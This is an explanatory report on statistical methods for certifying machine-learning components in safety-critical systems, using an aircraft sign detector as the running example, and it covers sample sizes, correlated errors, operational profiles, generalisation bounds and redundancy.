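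An exact binomial test needs only about 3,400 images for the same 99.9% confidence. The network passes if it misses no more than about 364 of them, or 10.7%, and a network with a true miss rate of 10% has a 90% chance of passing. The test needs fewer images than both Hoeffding versions mainly because Hoeffding's inequality holds for measurements between 0 and 1 with any distribution, so it must allow for a variance of up to 0.25. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.11 at a miss rate of 12.4%. The inequality also covers errors in both directions, while the safety claim needs only an upper limit.

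| Method | Confidence level | Images | Highest measured miss rate that passes | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, half the gap | 99.9% | 26,393 | 11.2% | over 99.9% |
| Hoeffding, full gap | 99.9% | 6,599 | 10.0% | about 50% |
| Binomial | 99.9% | about 3,400 | 10.7% | 90% |
| Binomial | 95% | about 1,500 | 11.0% | 90% |

Pai acknowledges that his number is pessimistic and that other methods need fewer samples if their assumptions hold. The binomial assumptions hold for independent pass/fail results, and Scovel and Steinwart (2018) point out in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* that the best possible test of such results is based on the binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for measurements that can take any value from 0 to 1, such as the overlap between two boxes.

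Testing the confirmed detections directly takes 14,978 complete encounters of twelve images each, or 179,736 images, compared with 26,393 for the test on single images. The single-image test needs fewer because it relies on the confirmation rule to turn a miss rate of 12.4% into a failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Pai derived the requirement by assuming that misses are independent, but he warns that testers can't rely on that assumption to verify it. A developer who tests only single images still has to show that the confirmation rule works on real sequences.

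### The risk of failing a good component

The confidence level protects the public from a bad component that passes by luck, but the developer also faces the risk that a good component fails by bad luck. A component with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it has only a 74% chance (0.9999²⁹⁹⁵) of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure. It would have to be about 28 times better than the limit to have a 90% chance of passing.

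Statisticians call the chance that a good component passes the *power* of the test. A larger test that tolerates a few failures has more power at the same confidence level:

| True failure probability | No failures in 2,995 cases | Up to 3 in 7,752 | Up to 10 in 16,959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (at the limit) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 46% | 77% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 47% | 87% | over 99% |
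| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 99% | over 99% |

A test that allows no failures requires the fewest test cases, but it is practical only for a component whose failure rate is far below the limit. A developer who expects a failure rate of half the limit should expect most attempts at this test to fail.

Anyone can calculate this table before the test. *Available Guardrails* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson bound is at or below the limit exactly when a component whose true failure rate equals the limit would have a probability of at most α of failing that few times or fewer. This determines how many failures a test can tolerate, and the developer can then use the expected failure rate to calculate the chance of passing. The expected rate should come from the validation data or a small pilot test, because estimating it from the test set would spoil that set for the test itself.

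*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for a component whose true failure probability is about half the limit. It uses the textbook confidence interval, simplified for small rates to r ± z · √(r/n), where r is the measured failure rate, n is the number of test cases, and z is 1.96 for two-sided 95% confidence. If r is half the limit, keeping the upper end of the interval within the limit requires n to be at least 2z² divided by the limit, or about 7,700 cases for a limit of 1 in 1,000. This is close to the plan in the table that allows three failures in 7,752 cases. But a component at half the limit passes that plan only 46% of the time, because its measured rate will often be slightly above its true rate, so the developer needs a larger test for a good chance of passing.

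The number of test cases needed also depends on how firm the limit is. Scovel and Steinwart describe a customer who asks for a 95% probability of good performance but, when pressed, would accept 93%. They suggest agreeing on a zone of tolerance between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable performance, where either verdict would be acceptable. If a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable and 1 in 10,000 is clearly good, the test only has to distinguish between these two rates. Bringing them closer together makes the test much larger.

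### Separate claims for separate conditions

A component can have a low failure rate overall but a high one in snow, so an authority may want the limit to hold in each condition separately. For 20 conditions and a limit of 1 in 100, a developer might test 299 cases in each, and if none fail, each claim has 95% confidence on its own. But if the component's true failure rate were exactly at the limit in all 20 conditions, and the results were independent, it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of wrongly passing in at least one.

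For 95% confidence in all 20 claims together, the developer can divide the error probability of 5% by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each. This is the *Bonferroni correction*, and it works whether or not the results are related. The number of cases per condition is then

n ≥ ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99) = 596.1, so 597

The total is 11,940 cases, compared with 5,980 without the correction. The correction only doubles the number, because n depends on the logarithm of the error probability.

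If the authority approves the component only when it passes in all 20 conditions, 299 cases per condition are enough without the correction. A component that exceeds the limit in snow, for example, must still pass the snow test to be approved, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. The correction is needed if the developer can drop the conditions where the component failed from the operational design domain and keep the rest, because any lucky pass then leaves an unsafe condition in the domain. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) calls for the cautious approach of dividing the error probability whenever a safety argument relies on several results at once.

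GS and colleagues used the correction to measure how much noise a control program can tolerate. They tested a simulated robot with nine combinations of disturbances, 10,000 runs each, and allowed a failure probability of up to 5%. In one combination, the robot failed in 4.64% of runs. The corrected bound was 5.14%, so that combination did not pass. Without the correction, the bound at 90% confidence would have been about 4.9%, and the combination would have passed.

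The developer's risk grows much faster than the number of cases. A component with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 in every condition is ten times better than required, but its chance of passing all 11,940 cases is less than 1 in 100,000. Allowing up to three failures per condition, with about 1,190 cases in each, raises its chance of passing all 20 tests to about one half. A developer should therefore split the domain into many conditions only where the failure rates are likely to differ.

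Rare conditions often lack data. Patel and Jung examined a detector that finds cars with a laser scanner, using recorded drives from the public nuScenes collection. They counted recordings rather than images because images from the same drive resemble each other. By their formula, showing that the error rate is at most 1 in 100 would take at least 368 test recordings in each condition. They had 67 in total, of which at most 12 were in rain. Even if the detector made no errors on 12 recordings, that would only rule out an error rate above 26%.

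### Stopping early

Collecting real encounters costs money, so a team might want to check the results as they come in and stop once they are good enough. The formulas above don't hold if it does, because they assume the team fixed the number of cases in advance. Ray and Thakkar make the same point about Hoeffding's inequality.

For example, a team could plan to test 2,995 cases and pass the component if none fail, extending the test to 4,742 cases if there is one failure and to 6,294 if there are two. Each plan has 95% confidence on its own. But a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets three chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 9.4%. Further extensions would raise it more. Starting again with new data after a failed test causes a similar problem, discussed in the section on acceptance.

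A *sequential test* lets a team safely stop testing at any time. One version, from the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, keeps a running score that compares two possibilities, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 (good) and one of 1 in 1,000 (bad). The score starts at 1. A passed case is slightly more likely if the component is good, so it multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. A failed case is ten times more likely if the component is bad, so it divides the score by ten. The team accepts the component when the score reaches 20. A component with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or higher has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that score, no matter how often the team checks it.

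| Failures so far | Cases at which the sequential test accepts | Cases in a test planned for that many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 5,900 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 8,400 | about 6,290 |

The sequential test needs more cases than a fixed test for the same number of failures, because it allows testing to continue after a failure. It still needs fewer cases on average. A component with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 reaches a score of 20 after about 4,500 cases, while a fixed test that it would pass 99% of the time takes 7,752. The team can also set a lower score at which it stops testing a poor component, though this will occasionally end the test of a good one.

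For some programs, combining testing with mathematical proof reduces the number of tests even more. In Ray and Thakkar's example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. Proof covers the other 99.43%, so each test drawn from the remaining 0.57% is worth about 176 ordinary ones. On programs with rare failures in a few such regions, their tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. But it works with whole-number inputs whose probabilities are known, and camera images don't fit that description.

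### Using what the developer already knows

A *Bayesian* calculation gives the probability that this component meets the limit, which a confidence level does not. It starts from a *prior*, which describes how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results.

The prior can matter a lot. If 900 of the earlier 1,000 components are bad, a component needs 517 cases without a failure before the probability that it is bad drops below 5%, compared with 76 if only 100 are bad. A common neutral prior, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, requires 298 cases without a failure for a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. That is one fewer than the ordinary test requires. Another widely used neutral prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, requires only about 190.

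Critics object that applicants can choose a prior that produces the result they want. They could start from the belief that the component is almost certainly good, run a few dozen tests and report a 95% probability that it is good. Even the two neutral priors differ by more than 100 in the number of test cases they require, and for a new kind of network there may be no record to show which prior is right.

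Defenders of the method reply that a prior is at least written down where a reviewer can challenge it, and that giving relevant experience no weight, as an ordinary test does, is also a judgement. Suppose an earlier version of the sign detector got through 200 comparable encounters without a failure. The neutral prior requires 298 cases, so counting the old encounters in full would leave 98 for the new version. Retraining may have introduced new mistakes, so the authority might judge that each old encounter should count as half a case, which would leave 198.

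The reply is convincing only if the applicant doesn't choose the prior alone. The authority could set it, or ask for the result under both a sceptical and an optimistic prior. If the sceptical prior requires 517 cases without a failure and the component has passed 600, the choice between the two priors no longer affects the decision. After 100 cases it still would, and the sensible response is to collect more data. A prior that assigns zero probability to the component being bad is unacceptable in any case, because no number of failures could then change the conclusion.

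## From test results to failure rates in operation

A test result describes the cases that the testers sampled. To estimate a failure rate in operation from it, the developer assumes that those cases were independent and that the component will meet the same conditions in operation, in the same proportions. Neither assumption quite holds for a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The developer can correct for both problems, but needs information that the test doesn't provide, such as how often there is fog.

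### Images that fail together

Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same sign in the same light. If glare hides the sign in the first image, it will almost certainly hide it in the second, so the second image adds little evidence. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly results within a clip depend on each other. It is 0 if a miss in one image makes a miss in another image of the same clip no more likely, and 1 if all images in a clip give the same result. With a miss rate of 10% and ρ = 0.5, a network that misses a sign in one image has a 55% chance of missing it in any other image of that clip.

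For n images in clips of m images each, the *effective sample size* is the number of independent images that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Pai calculated that the sign detector's test needs 26,393 independent images. If the team collects that many in clips of 12, and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to only 26,393 / 6.5, or about 4,060, independent images. His formula then gives a tolerance of 0.031, so a measured miss rate of 10% only supports a limit of 13.1%, which is above the permitted 12.4%. To make up for the overlap, the team would need about 171,600 images from 14,300 encounters.

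More images of the same signs would hardly help. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on human ratings of AI systems, uses the same variance formula and shows that a single group of observations is never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, a clip of 12 images is worth 1.85 independent images, and a clip of 1,000 is worth just under two.

The correlation depends on what the testers measure. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) describes a test set of 176 sequences made from 22 drone flight programs, with eight versions of each. For the drone's speed towards or away from the observer, ρ was 0.680 and the effective sample size was only 30.6. For its relative acceleration, ρ was 0.826 and the effective sample size was 26.0. These correlations are for properties of the flights, but a developer measuring a failure rate needs the correlation between the model's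 errors. The developer can estimate it by counting how often the model fails on both of two images from the same clip.

The effective sample size is an approximation, and a more cautious team would treat each clip as one case. Farooq et al. (2026) did this for the main comparisons in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, scoring each recording as a whole because neighbouring images are related. This left far fewer cases, with only 86 unsafe events per set-up in the analysis of early warnings.

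### How strong the effect can be

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) measured the effect for a network that recognises German traffic signs. They used sequences of images recorded as a car approached a sign, and added artificial rain, haze, dirt and other defects in realistic combinations. The network was wrong on 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over its outputs for ten images of the same sign was still wrong 3.69% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong less than 0.06% of the time, so the actual rate was more than sixty times as high.

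The researchers applied most of the defects to a whole sequence at once, which built some of the dependence into the data. But real rain lasts longer than the drive up to a sign. They also multiplied the estimated error probabilities of the separate images, which would be correct if the errors were independent, and found the result highly overconfident.

Failures of separate detectors that watch the same scene can also be correlated. If each of two detectors fails with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability q² + ρ · q(1 − q). For q = 1 in 1,000, this is 1 in 1,000,000 if the failures are independent, but about 1 in 10,000 if ρ is 0.1. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) shows that a second detector reduces the number of test images needed as much as an independent one would only if ρ is about as small as q, here about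 0.001.

### The braking system's requirements under dependence

The sign detector's required recall of 0.9 comes from a calculation that treats the twelve images of an encounter as independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, but argues that the requirements still meet the safety objective "by construction". A fixed network is at best right every time and at worst wrong every time, and random errors fall between the two. Since requirements based on random errors meet the objective, he concludes that any systematic behaviour that satisfies those requirements will too.

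A network can meet the requirement on single images and still exceed the limit of 2 failures in 10,000 encounters. Suppose it detects nine out of every ten signs in all of their images and the tenth in none. It then misses 10% of sign images, which the requirement allows. The confirmation rule needs detections in six out of twelve images, so it never confirms the tenth sign. The component therefore fails in 10% of encounters, which is 500 times the limit.

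A much weaker correlation between the images is enough to exceed the limit. In the table below, recall is fixed at 0.9 per image and only the correlation changes. The three middle rows use the *beta-binomial distribution*, in which each encounter has its own miss probability. Real networks may behave differently, but this distribution is a common choice for clustered results.

| Correlation between misses in one encounter | Failed confirmations per 10,000 encounters | Compared with the limit of 2 |
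|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5 | a quarter |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | just below |
| 0.1 | 81 | about 40 times |
| 0.5 | 726 | about 360 times |
| 1 (all twelve the same) | 1,000 | 500 times |

A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly all of the margin that Pai left by requiring a miss rate of 0.1 instead of 0.124. A test of recall may not reveal the problem. If 1 sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network never finds it, and misses on the others are independent, recall falls only from 0.9 to 0.8991, but the component fails in more than 10 of every 10,000 encounters, five times the limit.

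Pai replies that the independence assumption serves only to define the requirements, and that the component must also meet them on dependent data, meaning real image sequences. One requirement limits failed confirmations for the whole component, and a test on real sequences would expose a network that misses the same sign twelve times. The reply is sound as long as the developer carries out that test. It also means that a recall of 0.9 is only a design target, and that reaching it doesn't show that the alerting system is safe enough.

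The direct test, which requires 14,978 encounters without a failure for 95% confidence, counts each encounter as one case, so it doesn't matter how the twelve images in an encounter are related. The encounters must still be independent, which is easy to overlook when the same aircraft passes the same signs every week. Suppose the 14,978 encounters involve only 500 different signs, and the network always gives the same result for the same sign. If the aircraft will also meet other signs, the test contains only 500 independent cases. These support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 6 in 1,000, which is thirty times higher than the test was meant to show.

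### When a perfect test is less convincing than it looks

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if successive tests are linked and the assessor doesn't know how strongly. In the model they use, x is the failure probability per demand and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. A component passes n tests in a row with probability

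(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ) · x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If the tests are independent, λ equals x and the expression becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. The sign detector at its limit, with x = 0.0002, then has a 5% chance of passing 14,978 encounters. If λ is 0.5, the chance rises to 22%, and the team would need about 30,000 encounters to bring it back to 5%. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the component has a 0.9998 probability of passing any number of tests.

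A test without failures can't show which of these cases applies, because there was no failure for another to follow. The assessor has to judge this from how the team selected the tests. Salako and Zhao consider it reasonable to assume independence when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings return to a fresh state between them. Two signs at different airports on different days would fit these conditions fairly well.

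They also calculate the effect of a small doubt about whether the tests are independent, using a target of 1 in 10,000 from the safety system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Their sceptical assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively linked. Under the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that view, the assessor's confidence that the component meets the target rises at first as it passes more tests, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long perfect record becomes more and more likely to come from tests that could only succeed together.

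The fall depends on allowing for the most extreme link, with λ = 1, and on taking the worst case throughout, so it isn't a reason for a developer to test less. But it can happen in ordinary ways. The tests may all be too easy, or wrong labels may hide the failures. Checking the labels or visiting different airports might reveal these problems, but running another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not.

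### Weighting the results by the operational profile

Even a perfectly independent test gives the wrong failure rate if service conditions differ from test conditions. Where only the proportions differ, the developer can correct the result by weighting each condition by its share in the operational profile, as with the rain and snow images earlier. With made-up failure rates of 1 in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 in fog, the calculation looks like this:

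| Condition | Failure rate | Contribution with 10% fog | Contribution with 30% fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.00007 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.00100 | 0.00300 |
| Total | | 0.00109 | 0.00307 |

The same component fails nearly three times as often at the foggier airport. A single failure rate for all airports would understate the risk there.

The developer can treat upper bounds in the same way. Suppose the component passed all 29,956 tests on clear days and all 299 in fog. The results then support the two failure rates in the table as upper bounds, each at 95% confidence. If 10% of use is in fog, the bound on the total failure rate is 0.00109, with a joint confidence of at least 90%, since either bound could be wrong. Fog accounts for 92% of the total bound, so more tests on clear days would hardly lower it. Raising the number of fog tests to 2,995, again without a failure,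 would reduce it to 0.00019.

The shares in the profile are uncertain too. If fog could occur in anywhere from 5% to 15% of encounters, a cautious estimate uses 15%, which gives a failure rate of about 0.0016. A developer can narrow that range fairly easily with a year of camera footage from taxiing, because counting foggy encounters doesn't require anyone to label the signs.

Weighting can correct for changes in how often each condition occurs, but not for changes in the failure rate within a condition. If airports install brighter lights for foggy days, the old failure rate for fog no longer applies. Weighting also can't supply a failure rate for snow if the test contained no snow. Pai warns that the miss rate may drift as the inputs change, and wants developers to consider how long they can expect the inputs to remain stable. The failure probability then applies to that period, and monitoring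 in service is needed to detect when it ends.

### Dividing the inputs into small cells

"Fog" is a broad category. A detector may cope with thin fog and fail in thick fog, and its average for both depends on how much there is of each. The method of Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, applies the same weighted sum to very small regions of the input space, which they call cells:

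failure probability = the sum, over all cells, of (frequency of the cell) · (failure rate in the cell)

They demonstrate it on a simple problem in which a model sorts points on a square, each given by two numbers, into two classes. The calculation has four steps.

1. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells. Each is smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, so that a cell should have only one right answer.
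2. They estimate each cell's frequency from the collected data, using a smoothing method that also gives some probability to places near the data points.
3. They draw random inputs in each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. They add up the weighted failure rates and calculate how uncertain the total is.

The estimated failure probability was 0.49%. Giving all cells equal weight would have produced 0.30%. The first figure is higher because the model tends to make mistakes near the border between the two classes, where inputs are also common.

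The model's ordinary test error, however, was 1.8%. Dong and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile. If the test points also follow it, the test error estimates the same failure probability with fewer assumptions, so their estimate, about a quarter as high, needs an explanation. Their margin of uncertainty also looks too narrow. They report an upper bound of 0.4899%, but their own formula gives about 0.88% with the variance they list. The listed values may be standard deviations instead.

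If a cell contains labelled data points that agree, the method takes their label as the right answer for the whole cell. If the labels disagree, the cell lies across a border between classes, and the method cautiously sets its failure rate to 1.

Most of the difficulty is with empty cells, which contain no collected data. For these, the model classifies random inputs from the cell, and the method takes the majority answer as correct. This works if the model is right more often than not. But if the model gives the same wrong answer on 90% of the inputs in a cell, the method takes that answer as correct and records a failure rate of 10%. If the model gives that answer everywhere in the cell, the recorded rate is zero. The method is therefore least reliable where the model fails consistently, and consistent failures also defeat the sign detector's confirmation rule. Dong and colleagues admit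 that relying on the majority answer is a strong assumption if such regions exist, and suggest paying people to label some of these inputs.

The full method is impossible for images because it would need too many cells. With 250 divisions for each number, two numbers give 62,500 cells and ten give about 10²⁴. Each image in their case study of a simulated underwater robot contains 196,608 numbers. For images, they use a second network to compress each one to a few numbers, eight in the robot's case, and estimate the frequencies from those. They then test small regions around a random selection of the images they already have.

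That makes the calculation feasible, but the result covers only scenes like those the team photographed, because every region surrounds a collected image. A thousand slightly altered copies of one picture also shouldn't count as a thousand independent cases. The uncertainty calculation accounts for the random choice of regions, but not for errors in the estimated frequencies or in each region's failure rate. Dong and colleagues list learning the operational profile from sparse data among the unsolved problems. For the sign detector, a few well-chosen categories such as light and weather would probably give a more trustworthy total, because a reviewer can check their frequencies against airport records.

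### Use outside the tested scope

The weighted sum covers only conditions within the operational design domain, but people also use components outside it. Let p be the failure probability inside the domain and s the share of uses outside it. Kläs and colleagues give the total as

total failure probability ≤ p · (1 − s) + s

The last term reflects the worst-case assumption from their stop-sign example, that the component always fails outside the domain. They assume this because the possible inputs there are endless and nobody can test a representative sample of them. If 0.05% of uses fell outside the domain in the example with 10% fog, the total would rise from 0.00109 to 0.00159.

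The same share took up a quarter of the 0.002 allowed for missed stop signs. If the share exceeded 0.002, even a component that never failed inside its domain would miss the target. Assuming that the component always fails outside its domain can be very pessimistic. A car approved for Germany would probably recognise most French stop signs, since they look much the same. A developer who wants those successes counted can add France to the domain and test there.

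Statistics alone are usually not enough to determine the share. For the stop signs, Kläs and colleagues suggest using records of where the manufacturer's cars have driven, images those cars recorded, and the rate at which authorities have changed the design of signs. Experts have to estimate the rest, and should err on the high side to match the confidence level of the test. The share also grows with time as streets and signs change, so a claim about the total failure probability needs an end date. If the share grew by 0.0005 a year, the permitted failure probability inside the domain would fall from 0.0015 in the first year to 0.0005 in the third.

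A simple check can reduce the share of uses that are outside the domain and go undetected. Suppose half of the uses outside the domain happen abroad, and the car can detect 99% of those from its satellite position. The system then catches 49.5% of all uses outside the domain and can warn the driver. With no other safeguards, this raises the permitted failure probability from about 0.0015 to 0.00175.

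More advanced detectors compare each new image with the test data and raise an alarm if the image looks unfamiliar. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them, but doubt that a developer can rely on them in the calculation. Testers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on normal images, but not how often it catches abnormal ones, because that would require a representative sample of everything outside the domain, and no such sample exists.

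The sign detector's domain excludes night. If crews left the system on at night for 1% of all encounters with signs, those encounters alone would contribute 0.01 to the failure probability under the worst-case assumption, which is fifty times the limit. Improving the network's daytime recall could not offset this, but a light sensor that switches the detector off in the dark and alerts the crew could remove most of that contribution.

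## Failure probabilities too small to test

The sign detector is allowed to fail to confirm a sign in 2 of 10,000 encounters, and a developer can test that limit with about 15,000 encounters. Aviation's strictest objective, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, is far too small to test in practice. A test at 95% confidence would take about three billion independent hours without a failure, by the zero-failure formula. The last column below shows how long it would take to collect the required hours with the fleet in Rushby's calculation, 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

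| Development assurance level | Objective per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

If a component is allotted only a tenth of its function's allowed failure probability, its test must run ten times as long, and the developer can't change the component during that time. The test is expensive at level C, and at level B it would take longer than the aircraft's service life.

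These figures concern what a developer can prove, and a component may be much better than its test record shows. Many learned components, however, fail so often that a short test can rule them out. A network that errs on 1 in 1,000 images has a 99% chance of making at least one mistake in the first 5,000, so testing it on 5,000 images is usually enough to reject it for a level A function that depends on single images.

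### Two papers from 1993

The argument is older than the current interest in neural networks. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, made it in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000.

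They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from the failure rate as it falls with each bug fixed. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over six stages of bug removal. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the rate their example requires, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input at ten inputs per second. The program would reach that rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

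The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. If a system receives only one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 32. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an assessor with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate watches it run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another s hours without a failure is then t / (t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving the next thousand, but only about one chance in a million of surviving the next billion. Littlewood and Strigini thought that good engineering practice and other evidence could strengthen the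 case, but not enough to establish such low failure rates.

Standards have not fully resolved the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest level. Another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

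The arithmetic also applies to learned components, since it depends only on how often answers are wrong, but the shortcuts work less well. Retraining a network to correct one error can introduce others, so a developer can't assume that each fix lowers the failure rate. A computer can process stored images quickly, but somebody still has to collect and label them. If the sign detector's objective were 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour and it encountered one sign every two hours, it could fail only once in 500 million encounters, and the test would take about 750 million flights.

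### What training data can promise

Developers often have far more training data than test data, so a bound calculated from the training data looks attractive. Delseny and colleagues estimate how much data the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bound would need. Without its constants and its confidence term, the bound is

gap ≈ √(d / n)

where the gap is between training error and expected error in use, d is the VC dimension of the model family and n is the number of training examples. For a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 and a VC dimension of 100,000,

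n ≈ d / gap² = 10⁵ / (10⁻⁵)² = 10¹⁵

A camera taking ten pictures a second would need about three million years to collect that many. EASA's version of the formula contains a logarithm and would require about 27 times more examples. Even a tiny network with 301 parameters, which Delseny and colleagues treat as having a VC dimension of 301, would need about three trillion examples.

The VC bound is so loose because it must hold for every model in the family and for any distribution of data. *Rademacher complexity* takes the actual kind of data into account. Imagine giving the training images random "yes" and "no" labels, then finding the model in the family that matches them best. The complexity R is the average agreement, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect match. With probability 1 − δ,

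gap ≤ R + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Large image networks can often memorise random labels. R is then close to 1, and the bound allows any error rate at all.

A *PAC-Bayes* bound depends on how much the training changed the model. Before seeing the training data, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over possible networks. Training produces a second distribution, Q, which favours networks that perform well. One form of the bound is

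gap ≤ √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) )

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If this distance is 5,000 and there are a million training images, the gap is at most about 0.05 at δ = 0.05. The result applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from Q, whereas an aircraft would carry one frozen network.

| Bound | What the developer puts in | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
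| VC | Number of examples, complexity of the model family | Every model in the family, for any data distribution |
| Rademacher | Number of examples, the family's ability to match random labels on such data | Every model in the family, for that data distribution |
| PAC-Bayes | Number of examples, distance between P and Q | Average error of networks drawn from Q |
| Test set | Number of test cases and failures | The frozen model itself |

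PAC-Bayes methods have produced the best-known useful bounds for neural networks. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) proved an error of at most 16.1% for a network that sorts handwritten digits into two groups, compared with a measured error of 3.4%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2019) guaranteed an error of at most 96.5% for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, where guessing gives 99.9%. Developers can get much tighter bounds by using part of the data to choose P and the rest for the calculation, but the calculation then starts to resemble an ordinary test on held-out data.

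Better mathematics will not lower such bounds to one in a billion with realistic amounts of data. Even in the best case, with no training errors and no distance between P and Q, a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes bound needs about 15 billion examples to reach that level at 95% confidence. A million examples would almost certainly contain no failures whether the true rate was one in a billion or ten in a billion, so no formula can distinguish the two rates from those examples alone.

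For a neural network, the only practical way to meet EASA's request for generalisation bounds is EASA's own fallback, a bound calculated from the test set. The size of that set limits how tight the bound can be. The sign detector has a tolerance of 0.024 between its required test result and its permitted error in use. Under the simplified VC formula, guaranteeing that tolerance would require about 170 million training images, while a binomial test needs about 3,400 test images.

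Training-data bounds might still help a team compare models during development. However, the MLEAP Consortium warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so they can favour the worse model. The bounds also assume that the training examples are a random sample of the data the component will meet in operation. This no longer holds once a team adds extra snow images or altered copies of existing images.

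### Two channels, with and without common failures

A developer who can't test one component to such low failure rates could instead combine several less reliable ones. Suppose a function has two channels, each of which fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and the function fails only if both do. If their failures are independent, the function fails with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Supporting the figure for each channel would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, while testing the pair directly would take about 300 million.

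Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as thick fog. With p for the failure probability of one channel,

probability that both fail ≈ β · p + ((1 − β) · p)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail | Chance of seeing no joint failure in 30,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million | 99.7% |
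| 1% | 1 in a million | 97% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

If 1% of failures have a common cause, the pair fails together a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent. At 10%, it fails together a thousand times as often, but a test of 30,000 demands would still probably show no joint failure.

Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. In their example, three programs run once a second, and each fails with a probability of one in a million per run. If the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². They also describe programs that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no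 joint failure, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently, with a joint rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

Experiments give reason to doubt that different versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and far more of the failures coincided than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can disprove independence but can't establish it for very reliable programs. Two networks trained on the same images seem at least as likely to share weaknesses, because neither has been trained on cases missing from those images.

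A conventional safety monitor is a better candidate for the second channel because it can use different information. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. Ordinary software checks whether the runway's corners make geometric sense and whether the estimated position has jumped. The aircraft also compares the result with satellite navigation and radio guidance.

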